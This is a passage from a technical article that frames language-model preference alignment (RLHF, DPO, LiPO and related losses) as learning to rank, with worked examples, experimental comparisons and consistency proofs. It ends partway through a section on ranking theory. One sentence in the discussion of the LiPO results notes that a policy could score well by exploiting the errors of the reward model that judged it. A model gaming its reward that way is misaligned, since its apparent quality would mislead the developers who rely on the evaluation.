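# Preference Alignment of Language Models as a Learning-to-Rank Problem: What Theory Can and Cannot Guarantee

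## Preference data, reward scores and ranking losses

A language model assigns probabilities to text one word fragment (a token) at a time, and generates text by drawing from those probabilities. Developers first train it to continue text from the internet and then, in supervised fine-tuning, to imitate examples of good answers. Preference alignment usually comes next. People or another model compare two responses to the same prompt, and the developers adjust the language model towards the preferred kind of response.

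A comparison puts one item above another, so learning from comparisons is a ranking problem. Search engineers worked on such problems long before chatbots, in a field called learning to rank. The usual method there is to fit a function that gives each item a score, so that sorting by score puts the items in order. Most alignment methods minimise a loss (a number that measures how badly a model fits its data) taken almost unchanged from that field. This works in practice, but until 2025 and 2026 there was little proof either way about whether minimising the loss must produce the right order for large neural networks.

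### One prompt, two responses

Suppose two responses answer the prompt "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue." Response A uses an everyday comparison and is 100 words longer than response B, which gives a correct textbook account of how air scatters light. Of a hundred annotators, 70 would pick A and 30 would pick B. Real datasets seldom hold a hundred opinions on one pair, and often hold just one. Each record, called a preference pair, contains the prompt, the two responses and a label for the winner, so it doesn't show the 70 to 30 split.

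*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected such data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, and the team trained on all the pairs from one prompt together because the model overfitted when they shuffled the pairs. The contractors agreed on 72.6 per cent of comparisons. In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), agreement was about 73 per cent, ranging from roughly 65 to 85 depending on the annotator and the difficulty of the comparison. Two people drawn at random would agree on the sky pair only 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), so it is more contested than most pairs.

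Lambert (2025) observes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a strong model now picks the preferred response in most popular datasets, though frontier companies still treat human comparisons as a competitive asset. *Jais 2* (2026) used a frontier model to judge more than 200,000 pairs for its Arabic-centred models. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a set of over 100,000 pairs, in which the developers' own model scored the writing tasks and people annotated the instruction-following pairs.

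### From comparisons to scores

The usual bridge from comparisons to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength $p$ and assumes that item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p = e^{r}$, where the score $r$ can be any number, turns this into

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

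where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ and $y'$ are the responses, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Only the difference matters. For the sky pair the difference has to be $\ln(70/30) \approx 0.85$, and scores of 0.85 and 0 do the job as well as 100.85 and 100. The model is an assumption about people, and real preferences can break it.

The older of the two routes to a tuned model starts by training a separate network, the reward model, to produce these scores. Developers usually take the fine-tuned language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. Then they choose the network's parameters to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the logistic loss

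$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

averaged over all pairs, with $y_w$ for the winner and $y_l$ for the loser. Each training step pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down, with a force equal to the probability that the current scores give to the opposite result. If all hundred annotators label the sky pair, 70 labels push the gap open and 30 push it shut. At a gap of 0.85 the 70 labels push with force 0.3 each and the 30 with force 0.7 each, 21 against 21, and the gap stops moving. So with enough labels the loss settles on a gap that reproduces the split.

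Next comes reinforcement learning. The language model, now called the policy and written $\pi$, produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (typically PPO, proximal policy optimization) shifts probability towards responses that score well. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

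averaged over prompts. Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a fixed copy of the policy as it stood before this stage. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the responses that the policy writes, and it measures how far the policy has drifted. The constant $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. Without that price the policy would wander off to odd responses on which the reward model, having seen nothing like them, gives high scores for no good reason.

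### Direct Preference Optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. The method, DPO, rests on the fact that the objective above has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

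The constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. For any single prompt, the objective equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

The formula also shows how strongly $\beta$ affects $\pi^*$. The odds of A against B in $\pi^*$ are the reference model's odds times $e^{0.85/\beta}$. This factor is 7/3 when $\beta = 1$, the same as the annotators' split, and about 4,800 when $\beta = 0.1$, the value in the *Index SLM Technical Report*.

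As a recipe, though, the formula is useless, because nobody can compute $Z(x)$. The sum runs over every possible response, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are already $10^{500}$ responses of exactly 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by reading the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

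The troublesome term depends on the prompt and not on the response. Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the identical term, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only their difference. The term cancels. What remains is a loss that involves nothing but the policy and the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad s(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

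This is the reward model's logistic loss with the score replaced by $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which is called the implicit reward. A response has a high implicit reward if tuning has made it more probable, whatever its starting probability.

Suppose the reference model gives A a log-probability of −120 and B one of −115, and after some training the policy gives −117.5 and −121. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit rewards are 0.25 for A and −0.6 for B. The gap is 0.85, so the policy and the reference model together predict a 70 per cent probability that A wins. If the label is A, the loss on this pair is 0.36, and if it is B, the loss is 1.21. The policy doesn't have to generate any text for this calculation. DPO trains a classifier of pairs, much like a spam filter, and produces a text generator as a by-product. The classifier predicts the probability that the first response wins,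 and training uses the label to correct that prediction.

In principle, computing scores from the policy doesn't restrict which scores the method can express. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. They prove that equivalent rewards imply the same preferences and the same best policy. They also prove that, as long as the reference model gives every response some probability, each group of equivalent rewards contains exactly one that has the form of an implicit reward. The proof allows the policy to be any probability distribution, but an actual network has finitely many parameters, shared across all prompts, so it may be unable to represent the required distribution.

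In their summarisation experiment, GPT-4 as judge preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time, against 57 per cent for PPO at its best setting. According to Lambert, later comparisons put reinforcement learning slightly ahead, but DPO is far simpler to run and is still widely used. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) applied it straight after supervised fine-tuning, and *Jais 2* lists Qwen 3, Llama 4 and Phi-4 among the other open models trained with it.

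### The same problem in web search

*Efficient and Effective Tree-based and Neural Learning to Rank* (Bruch, Lucchese and Nardini, 2023) introduces the field through web search. A user types a query, and the engine must order a set of candidate documents. In practice, the ranker computes a relevance score for each document separately and then sorts by score, though it could in principle output an order directly. For training, human raters grade documents (say from 0 to 4), or engineers infer relevance from clicks.

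Measures of ranking quality depend on the positions of the documents after they are sorted by score. A tiny change in one score usually leaves every position the same, so the measure stays constant until two documents trade places, when it can jump. Neural networks train by gradient descent, which needs a slope to follow, but the slope of these measures is either zero or undefined. Most rankers therefore minimise a smooth substitute, as *TF-Ranking* (2018), a paper on a software library for training rankers, explains.

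The substitutes are pointwise, pairwise and listwise losses. Suppose a ranker gives scores of 12, 11 and 10 to three documents with grades 2, 1 and 0. A pointwise loss compares each score with its own grade, so it is high here because every score is off by 10, even though the order is perfect. A pairwise loss depends only on the gaps between scores, here 1, 1 and 2, all in the right direction. It measures how well those gaps predict which document in each pair should rank higher. A listwise loss treats the list as a whole. One such loss uses the Plackett-Luce model, an extension of Bradley-Terry in which someone picks the best item, then the best of the rest, and so on. Under this model, these scores give the correct order a probability of 0.665 × 0.731, or about 0.49, and training raises that probability.

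RankNet, a pairwise method from 2005, passes the difference of two scores through the logistic function and takes the negative logarithm of the result. The reward model is trained with the same loss. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) treats alignment as a ranking problem in which the prompt is the query, the responses are the documents and the implicit reward is the relevance score. When each list has two responses, the pairwise logistic loss is identical to the DPO loss.

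### Ranking error and its substitute

The theory needs a handful of definitions, and the notation of Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, serves well for most of them. Let $w = 1$ if the annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$ and $w = -1$ otherwise. A score function $h$ can be a reward model or an implicit reward, and $\Delta h = h(x,y) - h(x,y')$ is the gap it puts between the two responses. The ranking error is the probability that the scores order a pair against its label:

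$$R(h) = P\big(w \neq \mathrm{sign}(\Delta h)\big).$$

It is the thing one would like to make small, and it has the plateaus and cliffs of any ranking measure. The surrogate loss is the smooth function that training minimises in its place:

$$R_\Phi(h) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(w\,\Delta h)\big], \qquad \text{for instance } \Phi(u) = \log(1 + e^{-u}).$$

For the sky pair, with $\Delta h$ as the score of A minus the score of B, the two quantities come out as follows.

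| Gap $\Delta h$ | Order | Ranking error | Average logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | B above A | 0.70 | 0.714 |
| 0.10 | A above B | 0.30 | 0.674 |
| 0.85 | A above B | 0.30 | 0.611 |
| 3.00 | A above B | 0.30 | 0.949 |

The ranking error is at least 0.30 whatever the scores are, because 30 in every 100 annotators disagree with the majority. The logistic loss is lowest at the gap that matches the split, and that gap gives the right order. Away from this minimum, the two columns can favor different models. A gap of 3 gives the right order with a loss of 0.949, while a gap of −0.10 gives the wrong order with a loss of 0.714, so choosing the model with the lower loss would select the wrong order.

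A surrogate loss is consistent if, for any sequence of score functions whose surrogate loss approaches its lowest possible value, the ranking error also approaches its lowest possible value. The logistic loss is consistent on a single pair. If a share $\eta$ of people prefer the first response, the loss is lowest when the first response's score minus the second's equals $\ln\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$, which is positive exactly when $\eta$ exceeds one half. For many pairs, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that minimising the logistic loss recovers the preference probabilities on essentially every pair that the data compare, provided that some set of scores reproduces all the probabilities and the model can represent it.

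"Lowest possible" depends on the hypothesis class, $\mathcal{H}$, which is the set of score functions the model can represent. Classical theory lets $\mathcal{H}$ contain every function, but with a restricted class, minimising the loss can pick the worse ranking. Suppose the only scores available are $c$ times the length of the response in hundreds of words, with $c$ free. In the sky pair, A is one unit longer and wins 70 to 30. In a second, equally common pair, C is five units longer than D and loses 40 to 60. A positive $c$ ranks the first pair correctly and the second incorrectly, for an average ranking error of 0.45. A negative $c$ does the reverse, for an error of 0.55. But changing $c$ moves the score difference five times as much in the second pair as in the first, and the logistic loss reaches its minimum near $c = -0.05$. Even exact minimisation with unlimited data therefore picks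 the worse ranking. A neural network can represent far more score functions than this example allows, but still not every function.

Everything so far assumed that the averages were known. Training sees only $n$ labelled pairs, and the error on those,

$$\hat{R}_n(h) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[w_i \neq \mathrm{sign}(\Delta h_i)\big],$$

can be much lower than $R(h)$. Generalisation means that the difference $R(h) - \hat{R}_n(h)$ is small. The sky pair shows why it might not be. If the file holds one label, there is a 30 per cent chance that the label is B, and with three annotators and a majority vote the chance is still 22 per cent. Worse, the logistic loss on a single label has no minimum at a finite gap. It keeps falling as the gap widens, so a flexible enough network will grow ever more certain of a verdict that a different annotator would have reversed.

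Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models generalise to new annotators. They split their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4 per cent of the preferences of annotators in the training groups and 69.6 per cent of those in the group left out. The best achievable figure is below 100 per cent because annotators disagree with one another. If they split in the same proportion on every pair, an agreement rate of 72.6 per cent would correspond to splits of about 84 to 16, and no score function could do better than 84 per cent. If some pairs are more contested than others, the maximum is lower still.

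What ranking theory can guarantee for preference alignment depends partly on whether reducing the surrogate loss gives the right order for hypothesis classes like language models. Mohri and Zhong describe this question as largely unanswered for deep networks before their own work. The guarantees also depend on whether an order that fits the training pairs holds for new annotators, responses and prompts.

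On the sky pair, the logistic loss is minimized at a gap of 0.85. The hinge loss $\max(0, 1-u)$, familiar from support vector machines, is minimized at 1, and the squared loss $(1-u)^2$ at 0.4. With a 90 to 10 split, the gaps would be 2.2, 1 and 0.8. All three losses put A first in both cases. With one pair and unlimited labels, the choice of loss does not affect the order, so any reason to prefer one loss over another must come from the limits of the model or the data.

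## Alignment methods written as ranking losses, and how they perform

The choice of loss may matter in actual training, where the model and data are limited, even though it makes no difference on one pair with unlimited labels. Liu and colleagues at Google tested this in 2024 with a framework they called LiPO (Listwise Preference Optimization). They wrote the existing alignment methods as ranking losses, added several losses used in web search, and trained the same language model with each.

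### From documents to responses

LiPO treats responses as a search engine treats documents. Each prompt comes with a list of $K$ responses, and the score $s_i$ of response $y_i$ is its implicit reward. In place of a rater's grade, each response has a label $\psi_i$ between 0 and 1, which is its average probability of winning against the members of the list:

$$\psi_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} P(y_i \succ y_j).$$

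Suppose we add a third response, C, to the sky pair, which reads "Because of the sun." Suppose also that 70 per cent of people prefer A to B, 95 per cent prefer A to C, and 80 per cent prefer B to C. If a response's comparison with itself counts as one half, the labels are 0.717 for A, 0.533 for B and 0.250 for C.

Training minimises the average of a loss that depends on the labels and the scores, and the methods differ in the loss they use. The table below covers DPO, SLiC (Sequence Likelihood Calibration, 2023), PRO (Preference Ranking Optimization, 2023) and IPO (Identity Preference Optimization, 2024). The pairwise sums run over all pairs in which $y_i$ has the higher label, and $s_{(k)}$ is the score of the response with the $k$-th highest label.

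| Alignment method | Ranking loss | Loss on one list |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise logistic (RankNet, 2005) | $\sum \log\big(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\big)$ |
| SLiC, with scores relative to the reference model | Pairwise hinge (RankSVM, 2002) | $\sum \max\big(0,\,1-(s_i-s_j)\big)$ |
| IPO | Pairwise squared | $\sum \big(s_i-s_j-\tfrac12\big)^2$, times a constant |
| PRO and the list version of DPO | ListMLE (2008) | $-\sum_{k} \log \dfrac{e^{s_{(k)}}}{\sum_{j \ge k} e^{s_{(j)}}}$ |
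| Softmax variants of DPO | Softmax cross-entropy (ListNet, 2007) | $-\sum_{k} \dfrac{\psi_k}{\sum_j \psi_j} \log \dfrac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$ |
| LiPO-λ | LambdaLoss (2006 to 2018) | $\sum \Delta_{ij} \log\big(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\big)$ |

Liu and colleagues prove that DPO, SLiC and the list version of DPO match ranking losses, each in a line or two of substitution. The list version matches ListMLE, the Plackett-Luce loss from web search, which reduces to the ordinary DPO loss when the list has two responses. Rafailov and colleagues had already given this version in an appendix but had not tested it.

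The pairwise losses differ mainly in how they treat a pair that is already in the right order. The logistic loss keeps falling as the gap widens, while the hinge loss reaches zero at a gap of 1 and has no gradient beyond that. At a gap of 0.85, the logistic loss is 0.36 and the hinge loss is 0.15. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value in the LiPO experiments, a gap of 1 means that tuning has multiplied the odds of the winner against the loser by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million.

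### The lambda loss

Apart from the softmax loss, the older losses in the table depend on the order of the labels and not on their values. A list with labels 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 counts the same as one with labels 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, though the second list is close to a three-way tie. The lambda loss, which Liu and colleagues took from web search, corrects this by giving each pair a weight:

$$\Delta_{ij} = \big|G_i - G_j\big| \cdot \left|\frac{1}{D(\tau_i)} - \frac{1}{D(\tau_j)}\right|, \qquad G_i = 2^{\psi_i} - 1, \qquad D(\tau) = \log_2(1+\tau).$$

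The gain $G_i$ is the value of a response, and $\tau_i$ is its position when the list is sorted by the policy's scores. The discount $D$ grows with the position, so a good response counts for less further down the list. The total $\sum_i G_i/D(\tau_i)$ is DCG, a standard measure of search results, and $\Delta_{ij}$ is the amount by which DCG would change if the two responses swapped places. The gains of the best and worst responses differ by 0.98 in the first list above and by 0.02 in the second. If those responses hold the same positions in both lists, the pair has about 50 times as much weight in the first.

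The gains for the three answers about the sky are 0.643, 0.447 and 0.189. Suppose the policy ranks them C, A, B at first and A, B, C after some training.

| Pair | Difference in gain | Weight under the order C, A, B | Weight under the order A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.196 | 0.026 | 0.072 |
| A over C | 0.454 | 0.168 | 0.227 |
| B over C | 0.258 | 0.129 | 0.034 |

Under the first order, the two pairs that the policy ranks wrongly carry 92 per cent of the total weight. Once C drops to last place, the weight on B over C falls to about a quarter of its earlier value, because swapping them would now change only which is second. The weight on A over B nearly triples, because swapping those two would now change which is first. DPO gives every pair a weight of 1 in both orders. A correctly ordered pair can still have a large lambda weight, as A over C does here, but the logistic term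 that it multiplies shrinks as the gap widens.

### The LiPO experiments

Liu and colleagues used a dataset of Reddit posts with short summaries (TL;DR) and a set of Anthropic's dialogues in which people had marked the more helpful reply. The policy, a supervised fine-tuned T5-large (770 million parameters), generated eight responses to each prompt. A reward model with 11 billion parameters compared the responses in pairs and estimated how likely each was to win. Each response's label was the average of its estimates. The pairwise losses used every pair in the list, so they used the same eight responses as the list losses.

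Two judges then compared the tuned policies' responses with the reference texts in the datasets. One was the reward model itself, which the team called a proxy. The other was PaLM 2, a large Google model that had no part in the training. The table gives the policies' win percentages.

| Loss | TL;DR, proxy | TL;DR, PaLM 2 | Dialogue, proxy | Dialogue, PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise squared | 49.4 | 39.9 | 57.6 | 22.0 |
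| Pointwise sigmoid | 64.1 | 49.3 | 71.4 | 25.7 |
| Softmax | 75.4 | 58.6 | 73.2 | 28.9 |
| Pairwise hinge (SLiC) | 87.2 | 67.2 | 89.7 | 42.1 |
| Pairwise logistic (DPO) | 88.5 | 67.1 | 91.1 | 44.8 |
| ListMLE | 88.3 | 67.2 | 90.6 | 43.3 |
| Lambda loss | 90.6 | 68.1 | 92.6 | 47.9 |

The proxy figures should be read with care, because Liu and colleagues used the same reward model to label the training data, pick the best checkpoint of each run and judge the results. A policy that had learned to exploit the reward model's errors could therefore score well, and the reward model agreed with human labels on only 73 per cent of TL;DR pairs and 70 per cent of dialogue pairs. For this reason, the team also used PaLM 2 as a judge. With PaLM 2, the lambda loss leads DPO by 1.0 point on TL;DR, less than the margin of error of about 1.6 points on each figure. On dialogue it leads by 3.1 points, a larger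 lead than with the proxy.

The failure of the pointwise losses is much larger than any of this, and the implicit reward may partly explain it. The labels in every list average one half, so the squared loss is lowest when the implicit rewards also average one half. But for responses drawn from the reference model, the average implicit reward is $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, which is never above zero. The team drew its responses from a sharpened version of the reference model, one that favours likely words more strongly, which lets the average rise somewhat above zero. Even so, training has to raise the implicit rewards of all eight responses together, which does not help to order them. The sigmoid version, whose targets are centred near zero, did better. Pairwise losses avoid the problem because they depend only on differences between implicit rewards.

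Liu and colleagues attribute the weak softmax result to the labels. In search, this loss works best when the user clicks only one document, but eight responses from the same model are all plausible. If the better response always won, the top two labels in a list of eight would be about 0.94 and 0.81, and the softmax loss would be lowest when their scores differed by only 0.14.

Most of the losses performed better with longer lists, but on TL;DR only the lambda loss kept improving steadily as the lists grew. Holding the gain term, the discount term, or both constant in its weights made the results worse.

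With an 11-billion-parameter policy, the differences narrowed. On TL;DR, DPO scored 96.2 per cent under the proxy, ListMLE 96.0 and the lambda loss 97.3. Under PaLM 2 they scored 82.4, 82.0 and 83.8. The differences also narrowed among human raters, with the lambda policy's lead over DPO falling from 21 percentage points to 2. When shown one summary from each of the three small policies, raters chose the lambda policy's 40 per cent of the time, DPO's 19 per cent and ListMLE's 16 per cent, and had no preference in the remaining cases. For the large policies, the shares were 27, 25 and 19 per cent.

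The experiments don't explain why the lambda loss should work best. The first version of the paper left a theoretical explanation to future work. The version that Liu and colleagues published in 2025 doesn't give one either, and its proofs only cover the substitutions that match one loss to another. The question of whether minimising the list losses leads to the best ranking, given enough data, belongs to the theory of list measures.

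### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Later comparisons support the gap between pairwise and pointwise losses but find smaller differences among pairwise losses. In the most careful of these, *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) compared four pairwise losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) with four pointwise ones (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT). The pointwise losses raise the preferred response's score and lower the other's without using the difference between the two scores. They tuned each method separately over at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates.

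Adding and tuning $\beta$ raised ASFT's win rate on TL;DR by 43 points, more than any difference between the tuned methods. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the tuned pairwise methods won 19.0 to 21.5 per cent of comparisons on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, while the pointwise methods won 13.5 to 17.3 per cent. On every measure at this size, dividing the eight methods into pairwise and pointwise gave the most extreme result of the 70 possible divisions into two groups of four. The same split appeared with Mistral 7B. But on TL;DR with a 3-billion-parameter Llama, seven of the eight methods won between 90 and 93 per cent of comparisons, and the best method was pointwise.

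Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute this to the capacity a model uses to shift all the scores for a prompt together. Such shifts can lower a pointwise loss but don't change a pairwise one. On easy tasks the model has enough capacity for this anyway, and on very hard tasks neither kind of loss works well, so the difference between them should appear on tasks of intermediate difficulty. Their controlled experiments are consistent with this hypothesis, which would also explain part of the pointwise failure in LiPO.

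Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, went further and concluded that the loss function hardly matters. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with 20 variants of DPO, five times each, on pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems. Models trained with plain DPO solved 49.8 per cent of the test problems, and those trained with the hinge loss solved 49.9 per cent. No variant beat DPO by a statistically significant amount, and one, SimPO, was significantly worse at 38.2 per cent.

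The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Testing 19 variants against DPO calls for a strict significance threshold, and individual DPO runs varied by a standard deviation of 2.3 points. With only five runs each, a method as variable as DPO would have needed a lead of about six points to meet that threshold. ORPO led by 4.1 points and did not meet it. Li also found a bug that had kept the training data in the same order across many runs. After Li fixed it and reran five methods three times each, IPO scored 52.2 per cent and DPO 49.1, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.6. This 3.1-point gap is larger than the roughly one point that Li attributes to the choice of loss. Li also used each variant's published default settings, where Gorbatovski and colleagues saw the largest distortions.

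More troublingly, Li found that the order of the methods changed with model size. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO went from last place to first, with 85.8 per cent against 83.9 for DPO and 81.4 for IPO. On a harder set of mathematics problems, the five methods Li tested at the smaller size scored within 0.54 points of one another.

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study, covering more than 3,500 training runs with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. On TL;DR, DPO beat the fine-tuned starting model 69 per cent of the time and SLiC only 48 per cent, although the two losses had performed almost equally in LiPO. With 200 prompts per comparison, chance alone is unlikely to produce a gap of 21 points. But Spangher and colleagues ran DPO online, collecting new preferences on the policy's responses during training, so the gap may be due more to fresh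 data than to the shape of the loss. Their judge was right only about 70 per cent of the time.

Rankings of losses depend on both the training settings and the benchmark. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2025) reports that DPO, a length-normalised DPO and SimPO perform about equally well at their best settings but differ considerably at others. *LSC-DPO* (2026) reports a new test of Llama models released by SimPO's developers, each trained with a different preference loss. On ArenaHard with updated settings, all of them scored below the model trained only with supervised fine-tuning, although the preference losses had looked useful on two other benchmarks.

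### Pairs and lists in current training

Newer work is more favourable to training on lists than LiPO's ListMLE result was. In *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) had a reward model rank five responses to each prompt. They then trained with either DPO on pairs or its ListMLE version on whole lists, for the same number of steps. They measured how well the policy's length-adjusted probabilities reproduced the ranking, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. On a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, the correlation rose from 0.031 before training to 0.100 with pairs and 0.113 with lists. Lists also led on two other models, by 0.047 to 0.042 and by 0.453 to 0.448.

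Those gains are consistent but tiny, and the pairwise run may have covered fewer prompts in the same number of steps, because a list of five contains ten pairs. Haldar and colleagues' own loss did better, at 0.165 on the small Qwen model. Better ranking did not always mean better writing. An 8-billion-parameter Llama tuned with the ListMLE version won only 48.6 per cent of comparisons with its untuned base model.

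Other proposals also report gains over pairwise training, each with a different loss. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) fits models of how people choose from or rank several options, and outperforms its baselines on Llama, Gemma and Mistral models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. *Beyond Pairs* (2026) replaces the ordered list with a graph of preferences, and reports better results than pairwise and list losses on mathematics and programming problems. *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) reports gains over DPO from a softmax cross-entropy, the kind of loss that did poorly in LiPO. In each case the people who designed the new loss also ran the comparison, and no two of these studies used the same test bed.

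Developers still mostly train on pairs. Haldar and colleagues, writing in October 2026, describe current methods as predominantly pairwise and ranked lists as underexplored, and Tang and Feng said much the same a year earlier. Both teams are promoting an alternative, but the reports on open models that use DPO support their description. Reinforcement learning from preferences also uses the ranking loss, since developers usually train the reward model with it first, as in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026). The main exception is training on problems whose answers a program can check, which requires no preferences. In Li's experiments, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 58.0 per cent of the school mathematics problems after reinforcement learning of that kind, about nine points more than after DPO. When the training signal is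 a human or machine preference, the loss is most often RankNet's pairwise logistic loss, so a guarantee for that loss would cover both DPO and the usual reward model.

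## What ranking theory had proved before language models

Proving such a guarantee means deriving a fact about the order of the responses from a fact about the logistic loss. For a single pair, this takes a few lines of algebra, and statisticians had worked out the general case by 2006. The proof becomes difficult when one score function has to order many items.

### A pair on its own

Suppose that a share $\eta$ of people prefer the first response, and that the scores put it ahead by a gap $u$. The average logistic loss is

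$$L(u) = \eta \ln(1+e^{-u}) + (1-\eta)\ln(1+e^{u}),$$

and its slope is $\sigma(u) - \eta$, which rises with the gap and is zero only where the predicted probability $\sigma(u)$ equals the true share. That is the gap given earlier, $u^* = \ln\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$ (the log-odds of the preference), which always has the right sign.

Real training stops short of the minimum, so a useful guarantee also has to cover gaps that are only nearly right. Write $q = \sigma(u)$ for the predicted probability. The excess loss, meaning the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum, is

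$$L(u) - L(u^*) = \eta \ln\frac{\eta}{q} + (1-\eta)\ln\frac{1-\eta}{1-q} \;\ge\; 2(\eta - q)^2.$$

The middle expression is the KL divergence between the true split and the predicted one, and the last step is Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory. Now suppose that the scores have the order wrong. Then $\eta$ and $q$ lie on opposite sides of one half, so they are at least $|\eta - \tfrac12|$ apart, and the excess loss is at least $\tfrac12(2\eta-1)^2$. The wrong order raises the ranking error by $|2\eta - 1|$ (on the sky pair, from 0.30 to 0.70). Together these give

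$$\text{excess ranking error} \;\le\; \sqrt{2 \times \text{excess loss}}.$$

If the order is right, the left side is zero, so the inequality holds. It also holds for averages over many pairs if the score function can fit each pair independently of the others, because the average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average. An average excess loss of 0.005 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) therefore means an excess ranking error of at most 0.1.

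The error can come closer to this limit when the pairs are more contested. If every pair splits 55 to 45, scores that barely reverse every pair have an excess loss of 0.005 and an excess ranking error of 0.10, so the bound is almost exact. If every pair splits 70 to 30, each reversal adds at least 0.082 to the loss on that pair. An average excess loss of 0.005 then allows only 6 per cent of the pairs to be reversed, for an excess error of 0.024.

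Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, proves that smooth losses of this kind all have square-root bounds near zero, so a better proof could not remove the square root. The hinge loss, which has a corner, has a stronger bound on a single pair. The excess ranking error is never more than the excess hinge loss, so an excess hinge loss of 0.005 would mean an excess ranking error of at most 0.005.

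Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) extended work by Tong Zhang and showed how to derive such bounds for any loss that depends only on the gap. Their paper is about classification, where a model makes a separate yes-or-no decision on each input, but choosing the better of two responses is the same problem. *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms* (Duchi, Mackey and Jordan, 2013) restates the criterion that a convex loss $\Phi$ is consistent exactly when it has a well-defined, negative slope at a gap of zero. The slope of the average loss at zero is $(2\eta-1)\,\Phi'(0)$, which is negative when the majority prefers the first response. The loss therefore falls as the first response moves ahead, and convexity puts the minimum on that side. The logistic, hinge and squared losses all qualify. The loss $\max(0,-u)$, which is zero for every correctly ordered pair, does not qualify because it has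 a corner at zero, and its minimum on the sky pair is a tie.

### When the best gaps add up

With three responses, the score gap between the first and the third is the sum of the other two gaps. The scores therefore cannot fit each pair independently, and they can match the best gap for every pair only if those best gaps add up in the same way.

They do in two-class ranking, where users rate items as good or bad and the aim is to score good items above bad ones. Suppose that 40, 50 and 70 per cent of users would rate three answers as good. For each pair, two different users rate one answer each, and we keep the case only if one user says "good" and the other "bad". The expected results from 100 attempts per pair are as follows.

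| Pair of answers | Better answer wins | Worse answer wins | Best logistic gap | Best hinge gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 30 | 20 | 0.41 | 1 |
| 70% and 50% | 35 | 15 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 70% and 40% | 42 | 12 | 1.25 | 1 |

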